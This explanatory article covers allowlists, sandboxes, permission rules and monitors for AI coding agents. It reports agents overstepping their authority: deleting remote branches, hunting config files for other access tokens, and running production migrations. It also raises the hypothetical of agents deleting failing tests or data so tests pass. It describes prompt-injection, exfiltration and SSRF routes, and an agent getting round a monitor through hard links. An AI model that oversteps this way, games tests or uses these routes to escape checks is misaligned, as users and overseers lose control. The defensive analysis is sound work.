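# Allowlists and sandboxes for actions that AI models trigger: URL fetches, database queries, file access and shell commands

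## How a model's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over several steps. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, reads that text and carries out the actions requested in it, such as fetching a web page, querying a database, changing a file or running a command. Allowlists and sandboxes limit those actions. An allowlist names what the agent may do, and the software refuses everything else or sends it to someone for approval. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a running program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use both.

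A model's output becomes an action through a tool call, which is structured output that names an action and gives its arguments, such as an address or a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which a developer gives the model a list of operations and the form of their inputs, the model requests one, and the developer's code runs it and returns the result. Because the model executes nothing itself, every action passes through ordinary software, which can block it. For a few tools, including Anthropic's web search and web fetch, that software runs on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's program usually receives information about the action only after it has happened.

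### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types "run the tests and fix what fails". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps for nearly the same request: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The first test run goes through the following stages.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, its standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools. A developer can already rule out an action here. If the harness offers no shell tool, the model has no means of running a shell command.
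2. The model answers with a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints one from Codex: the tool's name is "shell", and the arguments give the command and the directory to run it in. The model may also decline to propose the action, though this stop depends entirely on the model's judgement.
3. The harness compares the call with its rules. One rule may allow the call and another may forbid it.
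4. If the rules do not settle the matter, a person or a reviewing model approves or refuses. (People who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them closely.)
5. The harness starts the test runner, inside a sandbox if one is active. From now on the operating system can refuse each attempt to open a file or a connection. Test runners start further programs, and in Codex these inherit the same limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page from mid-2026. Network requests may have to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that can turn away a forbidden destination.
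6. The command takes effect, and the harness appends its output to the conversation. The model then produces its next call.

After stage 6, only repair is possible, and it works for some actions and not others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so users can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that these copies don't cover remote systems such as databases and deployments. *Kairos* (2026) describes a research design for a monitor that handles everything an agent sends and receives. The monitor would hold changes to files and other state in a staging area and check them before committing them. It could also delay or block a message to an outside party, but no one can recall a message once it is sent.

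The edit that fixes the failing test goes through Claude Code's built-in file tools. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation as of version 2.1.285 (autumn 2026), these tools follow permission rules, and the sandbox covers only shell commands. Stage 3's rule check therefore applies to the edit, but stage 5's limits do not. The agent then runs the tests again with the same command, which now executes code partly written by the model.

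### What the four kinds of action can damage

A URL fetch may return a page containing text written to mislead the model, and the request may send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. The URL alone can carry a password, even if the request has no body. A fetch from inside a company's network may also reach services that outsiders cannot.

A database query can disclose, change or delete records. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, which would change the database's structure.

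Reading a file can expose keys and passwords. Writing one can destroy work or cause code to run later, because other programs execute shell startup files and git hooks, often with the user's full rights.

A shell command can fetch URLs, query databases and access files, since it can start any program the user could start. This makes it the hardest of the four actions to describe in a rule.

### Three causes of a harmful action

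Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or other input that a model treats as instructions. It can enter at stage 6, when the harness adds each tool's output to the conversation that already holds the developer's request. For example, a comment in a downloaded package reaches the model alongside the developer's words. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, which are open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. Codex labels its messages with roles of differing priority, but it relies on the model to apply the ranking.

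An agent can take a harmful action by mistake, without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the typical case as an agent that misjudges how far an action reaches, mistaking a shared resource for a test resource or a colleague's branch for its own.

The third cause is a model that understands the goal but goes further than the user authorised. One of Anthropic's agents, asked to clean up old branches, listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Another met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic lists separately a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. A control on actions can treat the two causes the same way, because in both the model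 proposes an action the user did not authorise.

Suppose the agent handling the developer's request deletes a data directory because its contents make a test fail. The agent may have followed instructions in a planted comment, misidentified the directory as temporary files, or put passing the test ahead of keeping data it had identified as important. The harness receives the same command in each case. A control that acts on the command, or on the deletion itself, doesn't depend on why the model issued the command. A control that relies on the model to detect the problem has to handle each cause separately, and during an attack it relies on the component under attack. Pirch and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats a user, by mediating its actions, and that protections must hold even after an attacker has taken control of the model's output.

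*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a file-management agent with forged instructions in its memory. Defences written into the prompt worked for only some models, and attackers could get around them. A monitor outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials it removed no file outside the permitted scope. Because these checks are deterministic, the paper presents the figures as evidence of correct construction, not as an estimate of robustness. A more informative result is that the setup still led to deletions inside the permitted scope in 31 of 42 "confused deputy" trials, where a component with genuine authority ends up misusing it.

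A second model can act as the reviewer at stage 4 so that the agent doesn't make the decision, but the decision still depends on judgement. Anthropic's reviewing model let through 17% of 52 overeager actions collected from real sessions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

### Allowlists and denylists

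In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an *allowlist* as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows, and a blocklist, or denylist, as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks. The difference matters most in practice for items that nobody thought to list, which the software refuses or submits for approval under an allowlist but lets through under a denylist.

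People soon complain about a gap in an allowlist because it stops legitimate work, but ordinary use gives them no reason to notice a gap in a denylist, which lets a harmful action through.

One product may use both an allowlist and a denylist. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code sandbox uses an allowlist for writing, so commands may write only to the workspace (the directory in which the agent is meant to work), a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. The list of permitted network domains starts empty. For reading, the sandbox uses a denylist, and a sandboxed command can read the whole computer except for directories that someone has denied. There is no built-in list of credential files, so a user's keys stay readable until the user adds them to the denylist. Reading is probably open by default because compilers and test runners read libraries from all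 over a disk.

An allowlist can also permit more than its author intended. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows anything a Python program can do. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, in which the reviewing model replaces most approval prompts, the harness drops rules known to be this broad. The list of rules to drop is itself a denylist, and Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

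### Checking the request and limiting the process

The rule check at stage 3 happens before anything has run, so the harness has to infer from a command string or an address what will happen. The sandbox at stage 5 works on the running process and needs no inference, because the operating system blocks a forbidden write when the program attempts it. The advantage, according to Anthropic's documentation, is that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

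Test commands often do more than their names suggest. A rule may allow the project's usual test command by matching its text, but that match doesn't check what the test files contain. A text rule also doesn't check the programs that a command starts. For example, Claude Code users can exempt a named tool such as docker from the sandbox, but the harness matches the exemption against the text of the call, so a script that calls docker internally stays in the sandbox. That is harmless, but a rule that forbids a command would have the same gap, and a script could still run the forbidden command.

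A sandbox has to restrict both file access and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains that a compromised agent could read private keys and send them out if its network access were not limited. If only its network access were limited, it could alter the system around it to gain the network access it lacked.

The operating system has no information about the purpose of an action. An agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing them stays inside the workspace and within every sandbox limit. A check on the request can at least examine the command and sometimes compare it with the user's words. Even that may not be enough information. *Kairos* points out that authorisation often depends on where a request came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can write down in advance. In such cases, a monitor that can only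 allow or block requests will either refuse useful work or let attacks through.

### The Anderson requirements

The standard for judging such mechanisms is older than the personal computer. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer and did little about a legitimate user who wrote a program to subvert it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user's programs may do. The mechanism that does the comparing must meet three requirements:

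- Nobody can tamper with it. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It is always invoked. If it is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise no one can establish that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied the test to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and the confinement was off while it handled those calls, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would also fail the test, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions at the time, far too many to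 analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

Much like GCOS, an agent's harness is a large program with broad rights that acts for a party it cannot trust. Pirch and colleagues report that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model interface, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain, with no separate monitor beneath them. The coding products do better, but their sandboxes have gaps. Bolin writes that, as of January 2026, the Codex sandbox applied only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox also leaves out the file tools and the helper programs that the harness starts. By Anderson's second requirement, each of these is part of the security apparatus. To prevent tampering, Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the harness's own settings files, even inside the workspace,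 because a command that could edit them could grant itself new permissions.

The size requirement is the hardest for a large harness to meet, and one response is to move the decision into a small separate component. *Agenra* (2026) checks each tool call in a compiled core whose functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It aims to block calls that break the installed policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The proofs cover the core, but the application still supplies the rules, the tool descriptions and the list of trusted sources, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. If an attacker has altered the address directory that a rule relies on, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and approve the wrong address.

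## Rules, approvals and exceptions

At stage 3, the harness checks the call against its rules, then allows it, refuses it, or asks for approval. Because several rules may match the same call, the harness needs an order of precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, Claude Code looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. How specific a rule is doesn't affect this order. If a user denies every command that begins with "aws" but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code refuses that one too. Codex uses the same order, and OpenAI's *Rules* calls the three decisions "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow".

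With this order, someone can add a refusal and know that it will hold without reading all the other rules. But a pair of rules can't express "refuse everything except this". To get that effect, the person writing the rules has to leave out the broad refusal and rely on the default for actions that match no rule.

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines what happens to a command that matches no rule. Manual mode asks the user about most shell commands but runs a built-in set of read-only ones without asking. Auto mode passes the decision to a reviewing model, "dontAsk" mode refuses the command, and "bypassPermissions" mode runs it. The same set of rules therefore works as an allowlist in "dontAsk" mode and as a denylist in "bypassPermissions" mode. Codex's command rules instead control what may run outside the sandbox. A command that matches no rule can still run inside the sandbox,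 and an "allow" rule lets a command run outside it without a prompt.

### Merging rules from several files

Claude Code takes settings from five levels. From highest to lowest priority, they are the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the user's own settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. For a setting with a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it. It combines lists, including permission rules, across all levels. Because it checks deny rules first, a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other.

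Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, are an exception. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block if the machine has no managed settings and the user has not logged in with a team or enterprise account.

Combining an administrator's list with a developer's is safe when the lists block actions but risky when they allow them. A developer can add to an administrator's list of directories that commands may read, unless the administrator also turns on a setting that makes the organisation's list the only one that applies. Anthropic offers a similar setting for permission rules as a whole.

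As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how Codex administrators can set "requirements", which users cannot override, and "managed defaults", which users can change during a session. Command rules in the requirements can only prompt for approval or forbid a command. Codex applies the most restrictive decision, so adding such a rule cannot loosen existing restrictions.

Codex takes requirements from OpenAI's cloud service, macOS device management and a file on the machine, in that order of precedence. For each field, it uses the value from the first source that sets one. But someone who belongs to two user groups gets only the requirements of the first matching group, and Codex does not fill in missing fields from the second. An administrator who puts a restriction in the second group's file may wrongly assume that it applies to people in both groups.

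### Rules that arrive with a repository

A team can share rules by keeping a settings file in its repository. This file should be able to tighten the rules for work on the repository but not loosen them. If it could grant permissions, a stranger who wrote a repository could decide what runs on the computer of any developer who opened it. A prompt injection could also lead an agent to edit the file and give itself a permission for later use.

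Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but holds back the project's allow rules and any extra directories until the user accepts a trust dialog that lists them. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* states that Codex loads a project's configuration files only when the user trusts the project, so an untrusted project's rules that forbid actions don't load either. To keep an agent from changing the rules, Codex makes the project's ".codex" and ".git" directories read-only even when the workspace is writable, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

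The trust dialog only works if someone reads it, and Claude Code never shows it in non-interactive runs, which are common in scripts. Anthropic advises users to decide what an unfamiliar repository may do before starting such a run, for example by having Claude Code ignore the project's settings files. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set points with the user's full access. Users can turn them off in their general settings, but the project's settings take precedence and can turn them back on.

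Letting project settings override user settings works for preferences such as the choice of model, but for security settings the user's choice should take priority. Anthropic has fixed several security settings one at a time. Before version 2.1.257, a project's file could start sessions in "bypassPermissions" mode. Before version 2.1.285, it could re-enable retrying commands outside the sandbox after a user had turned this off in their general settings.

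### OpenAI's configuration for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) includes parts of the configuration that OpenAI's own engineers work under. Its stated aim is to let low-risk, everyday actions run without interruption and to hold riskier ones for review.

The requirements permit a read-only sandbox mode and one that limits writing to the workspace, but not the third mode, full access. A separate file of ordinary settings adds each engineer's "development" directory to the writable area. This helps with work that spans repositories, but it also lets an agent working on one project change the others in that directory.

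The published excerpt's network rules allow Microsoft's login host and OpenAI's own subdomains, and deny pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar domains, so the practical effect of denying pastebin.com is that neither a person nor a reviewing model can approve it. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which reduces exposure to planted instructions. Unlike the product's default, the configuration lets commands reach services on the engineer's own machine. *Agent approvals & security* recommends that setting only for people who intentionally want wider access to local and private addresses.

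OpenAI shows two command rules, both of which grant permission. Each matches the first words of a command, after Codex has split the command into parts. One lets engineers view and list pull requests with GitHub's command-line tool. The other covers the "get", "describe" and "logs" operations of kubectl, a program for managing clusters of servers. Since "allow" means running outside the sandbox, these commands run with the engineer's own access. Read-only operations can still expose secrets, because "get" can print any kind of object that the engineer may read, and clusters often store passwords in such objects. Both rules are in an ordinary rules file because the requirements cannot grant permission.

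Codex also logs prompts, approval decisions and blocked connections, and a separate AI agent at OpenAI uses those logs to sort security alerts. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the controls stopped something harmful, so the configuration is evidence of what the company finds workable, but not of how much protection it gets.

### Approval fatigue and the 84% figure

In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded by letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox, which it reports cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

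The figure counts prompts and comes from Anthropic's own staff. The company does not give the number of users, the period, the kinds of task, or how many attacks or harmful commands were stopped. Switching off every prompt without adding a sandbox would cut prompts by 100% but make users less safe, so the value of the reduction depends on how well the sandbox protects them.

Anthropic's claims about that boundary have become more cautious. The post stated that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", but Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 states that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". Anthropic also does not report whether people read the remaining approval prompts more carefully, as one would expect if fatigue is the problem.

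### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can take over the approvals that remain. Codex's version, Auto-review, covers only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or contacting a blocked host. The model checks the planned action and recent context for exfiltration, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule, and the policy blocks critical-risk actions outright. If the review fails, times out or produces an answer that Codex cannot parse, the action does not run. Refusing an action when the control is missing, broken or inconclusive is called failing closed.

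The main argument for such a reviewer is that, unlike a sandbox, it can compare an action with what the user asked for. It also doesn't become less attentive after many requests, and it doesn't interrupt anyone.

The main argument against using a model to review actions is that it makes mistakes, and text written by an attacker can cause them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, on recorded sessions from two benchmarks. In 344 of the sessions, an agent pursued a harmful side task along with its main one. With its default rules, the reviewer caught 91.6% of these and wrongly blocked something in 9.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. A detailed written policy reduced false alarms to 3.5%, but detection also fell, to 89.2%, because the model was inconsistent about requests to addresses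 outside the policy's allowlist.

Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour the command line doesn't reveal. The reviewer could also reach different verdicts on the same session in different runs. However, these sessions are somewhat unfavourable to a reviewing model, because the researchers selected those that their own rule-based monitor could handle. This leaves out attacks that can be detected only by understanding the content.

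If a reviewer wrongly approves a command that stays in the sandbox, the sandbox still limits the damage, but there may be no such limit after it wrongly approves a request to leave. Auto-review decides many requests to leave the sandbox, so its errors can do serious damage even if they are rare.

### Exceptions to the sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, a shell command can run outside it in three ways, according to the October 2026 documentation.

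The first is a retry outside the sandbox, which the model may request when a command fails inside it. The user decides in Manual mode, the reviewing model decides in auto mode, and the retry runs without a prompt in "bypassPermissions" mode. An existing allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Someone who added an allow rule for a download tool to avoid repeated prompts has therefore also allowed it to run outside the sandbox, perhaps without realising it.

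Users can also exclude commands from the sandbox in advance. They may need to do this for Docker, which runs programs in containers and does not work inside the sandbox. An excluded command has no file or network limits, but it still goes through the normal permission check. Anthropic warns against patterns that cover a language interpreter, a script in the workspace, or a tool that acts on a file there, because the agent can write such a file and the excluded command would then carry out its contents with the user's full access. Often a tool needs only one more writable directory or permitted host, and granting that keeps it in the sandbox.

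Finally, the sandbox may fail to start because a required program is missing or the operating system does not support it. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox. This behavior, called failing open, means a setup error can remove the protection.

| Exception | What closes it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Retry outside the sandbox | Setting "allowUnsandboxedCommands" to false | Excluded commands, and most commands that users type themselves |
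| Excluded commands | For a repository's entries: the same setting, made by an administrator or on the command line (from version 2.1.282) | Entries in the developer's own general settings |
| Sandbox cannot start | Setting "failIfUnavailable" to true | Nothing, because Claude Code exits at startup |

An organisation needs both settings in the table, because turning off the retry has no effect on a machine where the sandbox never started. But "failIfUnavailable" also stops Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where the sandbox does not run, so developers there must work in a Linux environment or a container. Administrators have no setting to block the exclusions that developers write for themselves. In "bypassPermissions" mode, sandboxed commands can also contact hosts outside the network allowlist unless a strict setting is on.

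Codex can also fail open. *Managed configuration* explains that Codex fetches an organisation's cloud-managed requirements on a "best-effort basis" and keeps a signed copy. If the fetch fails and it has no valid copy, Codex continues without those requirements. An organisation can guard against this by also placing requirements on the machine. OpenAI uses local files and macOS device management alongside cloud-managed requirements for its own staff.

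### Rules derived from the task: ClawGuard

The rules described so far apply to every task, so an agent asked to summarise one document usually has the same permissions as one asked to rebuild a project. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fit the permissions to the task.

The system asks the model for a set of rules before the agent makes any tool call. At that point the model has only the user's request, so a web page or file cannot influence the rules. They list the commands, file paths and network destinations that the task needs. The user can correct them before they take effect, but cannot remove fixed basic prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the rules. It refuses a call if any part matches a prohibition, allows it if every part matches a permission, and otherwise asks the user. If the user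 does not answer in time, the call does not run.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with five models on OpenClaw. Attacks through web pages and files already failed at least 92.78% of the time without ClawGuard, so there was little left to gain. With it, at least 99.08% failed for every model. The gains were larger where attackers had hidden instructions in add-on "skills" or in the descriptions of outside tools:

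| Benchmark | Attacks prevented without ClawGuard | Attacks prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (skills) | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox (outside tools) | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench (outside tools) | 75.86% | 94.21% |

These are averages over the five models, and the strongest model gained much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already prevented 97.62% of the SkillInject attacks by itself.

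On harmless tasks, agents kept 87.4% of their usual success rate when ClawGuard refused everything that needed approval, and 95.1% when a user could approve up to three actions per task. Web tasks suffered most because they involve many different sites. In the security tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every request for approval. The 95.1% figure comes from a more permissive setting, and the study does not show how many attacks would succeed if real people answered the requests. Users also have to check the rules at the start of each task, which could become tiring.

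ClawGuard also depends on the model that writes the rules. In a separate test with suspicious skills from a public collection, the weakest model prevented only 67% of data exfiltration with ClawGuard, compared with 41% without it. The SkillInject attacks that remained hardest to stop corrupted the agent's results using only permitted tools. One skill told the agent to give certain websites a high score instead of reviewing them, and others slanted the wording of medical documents.

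### Rules that depend on earlier actions: Tether

ClawGuard checks each call separately, as do the command rules in Claude Code and Codex. This is a problem when the same command is harmless at one moment and harmful at another. For example, an agent might upload a public report, copy a confidential inventory into the report file, and upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command must allow both or refuse both.

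*Tether*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, solves this by recording where sensitive data has gone. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, traces the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then infers a series of simpler actions from this trace, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

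The record has three parts, written S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of the most restricted data that has entered the agent's context, P is the agent's privilege level, and σ gives a label to each file or network address. For confidentiality, the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. Writing a ⊔ b for the stricter combination of two labels, the main updates are:

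- Reading file r into the agent's context changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Writing to file r from that context changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T.
- Copying file a to file b gives b the label of a, combined with a label for b's directory.

An upload changes none of these. The policy checks the labels first, and in the paper's example it permits an upload to an unapproved host only if T ⊔ σ(file) is Public. The inventory is Sensitive, so copying it makes the report Sensitive too, and Tether refuses the second upload. Tether would still refuse it if the data passed through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

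The researchers proved two sets of results in Lean. One set consists of four properties that hold for any choice of labels. First, adding permissive rules cannot override an existing local refusal. Second, a refusal by a required policy holds whatever the other rules, defaults or grants allow. Third, the order of the rules does not affect the decision. Fourth, a refused action leaves the security record unchanged.

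The other results concern the particular policy used in the experiments. They hold for any starting record and for any sequence of allowed actions, however long:

- If the agent's context starts without Secret data, none enters it.
- After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, the policy refuses any increase in privilege.
- The policy refuses every change to a protected system path, apart from listed exemptions.
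- After the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, the policy also refuses changes to any protected path that is not a cache.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts or the application's own services.
- The policy refuses every upload or other transmission to a host on the blocklist.
- If there is a host allowlist, the policy refuses network actions involving any host other than local ones, the application's services and those declared for the task.

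All of these proofs cover only the simplified actions. They don't show that Tether infers the right actions from what a program does, and they assume that the operating system, the tracing tool and the proxy work correctly. If the tracing misses a copy, the file keeps a label that is too low, and the policy may allow an unsafe upload even if its rules are applied correctly.

Sistla and colleagues found such gaps in their own tests. They tested the inference step with randomly generated chains of file operations, and had an AI agent try to get around the monitor in ten tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file more than one name. After repairs, the agent's success rate fell to 0% against the third version.

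On the benchmark sessions described above, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. Fifty of the 74 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, some made by package installations. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along with other files. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the secret files' contents, so it treats them as used.

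The perfect detection rate applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. Tether cannot yet follow data through background processes or databases, though a stricter policy can block both. The researchers also judged that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other needed a model to examine the content, for example to notice malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. They had refined the policy over several rounds by running it on benchmark sessions, so the error rates on unfamiliar tasks could well be higher.

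## Fetching URLs

An agent can send a request to the internet without running a command. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, for example, works inside the harness and outside the sandbox, so its safety depends on permission rules and approvals. Chat assistants fetch pages, images and link previews in a similar way, often without a click from the user. (Requests from shell commands take a different route, through the sandbox's proxy.)

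### Pages, images and link previews

Claude Code may fetch an address supplied by the user or by the model, which may have found it in search results. According to Anthropic's documentation of December 2026, for most pages the main model submits a question and a second model call answers it from the page's text, so the main model doesn't see the full text. This probably reduces how much planted text reaches the main model, but any private data in the address has already left the machine by the time the page is read.

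An image can cause a request without any tool call. Many chat interfaces display Markdown, a plain-text format in which an image is written as an address, and they fetch the image once the model has written that address. Willison (2024), a developer who tracks such cases, argues that any chat interface with this feature has an exfiltration flaw if it handles both private data and untrusted text. GitHub's Copilot Chat had this flaw until GitHub stopped displaying images from untrusted domains. Earlier examples included ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

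Link previews can trigger requests for URLs in both user messages and model output. When a user mentions a link, an assistant may fetch the page's title and description and add them to the prompt. When the model writes a link, a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram may fetch a preview. The messaging app makes that request, so the harness's URL rules don't apply to it. The security company PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw has this weakness by default when people use it through Telegram. Slack lets a program turn off previews for the messages it posts. Willison (2024), citing the security researcher Johann Rehberger, suggests this as a protection.

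### Requests to internal services

In server-side request forgery, an outsider makes a server send requests to destinations the outsider chooses. The server usually has more access than the outsider. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes a service that fetches an image from any URL a visitor supplies. If the service can reach a company's internal network, a visitor can supply the address of an internal page and receive its contents. Some URLs refer to files, so the service might also return a file from its own disk. An attacker who never sees the response may still learn something from the status code or how long the request took.

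The flaw is older than AI agents. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, added it to its list of the ten main risks in 2021. OWASP's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) explains that the flaw ranked first in a community survey, although the data showed a relatively low incidence.

Cloud servers are a valuable target because many can obtain credentials from a metadata service at a fixed local address. *Server Side Request Forgery*, a chapter from the University of Wisconsin, discusses the breach of the bank Capital One, in which an attacker used a forged request to obtain credentials and later used them to control other resources. The chapter attributes the breach to a misconfigured firewall and a server that accepted an outside connection and forwarded the request.

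*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can describe a request to an agent in ordinary language, without supplying the URL directly, and let the model work out which tool and parameters to use. If the agent runs on a developer's laptop, the internal services it can reach may include test servers and databases that have no password because only local programs can connect to them. A service's response enters the model's context, and the attacker then needs another request to send it out.

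### Private data in the address

An ordinary page fetch can leak private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. If an attacker gets a model to fetch a URL that contains private data, the site's owner can read the data in the log, whatever the page contains.

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested whether instructions in a web page could make qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, leak a secret. They put a made-up secret in the model's context and asked it to summarize a page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained instructions to send the secret to another server. A request reached that server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), compared with none of 120 runs on harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a normal-looking answer, so a filter on the model's answers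 would have missed them.

In half of the 480 runs, the model was instructed to split the secret across several requests. This made each request less conspicuous, but the share of runs in which anything reached the server fell from about 99% to 77%. The paper also reports how often sensitive data appeared in the first request and in the first three, but the figure for the first three is lower, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

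The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
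| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest, because the model tried to leak data in every run and never succeeded. There were also no leaks with the two filters, but the model made few or no attempts in those runs. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't affect the model's first attempt, so something else probably differed between those runs and the others.

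The test conditions favoured the attacker, since the secret was in plain view and the model had almost no other instructions. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The ClawGuard results are evidence against this, since the models in that study resisted most attacks through web pages and files even without extra protection. The 88.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to current products. The allowlist's protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, but the test used a server that was plainly outside the list.

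### A safe sequence for one request

An allowlist only works if the program connects to the host it checked. The sequence below combines recommendations from MDN and OWASP with fixes that software projects made after failures. Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces the OWASP recommendations.

1. Parse the URL once into its scheme (such as "https"), host, port and path, and use only these parts from then on. This prevents parser disagreement, where the check extracts one host from the text and the program that makes the request extracts another.
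2. Compare the scheme, host and port with an allowlist. The scheme check prevents requests for local files, the host check prevents requests to unapproved sites, and the port check prevents access to other services on an approved host.
3. Resolve the host name to its numerical IP addresses. This prevents a public-looking name from concealing an internal destination.
4. Refuse local, private and metadata addresses, unless an administrator has deliberately allowed one. This prevents server-side request forgery through a name that passed the earlier checks.
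5. Connect to an address that passed, without looking the name up again. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which the owner of a name changes its address between the check and the connection.
6. If the response is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new URL, and stop after a fixed number of redirects. This prevents an approved site from forwarding the request to an unapproved one.

If any step fails or gives an unclear result, the program should refuse to fetch the URL. At step 5 it must also keep the original host name, because the site's security certificate is normally issued for the name, not the address.

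Step 1 has proved difficult. vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, can fetch images and other media from addresses that users supply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026), an advisory published in January, describes how vLLM used one parsing library to check the URL's host and another to fetch the media. The libraries interpreted a character differently, so an attacker could get past the check and make vLLM send requests to internal services. Version 0.14.1 included a fix, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the fix failed in one of the two loading functions, where the check and the request still used different parsers.

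Developers who choose a matching pair of parsers can easily overlook a second function, or a later update that changes one of the parsers. A more reliable fix is to build a new URL from the parts that passed the check, in canonical form (the single standard spelling of an address), and give only that URL to the program that makes the request.

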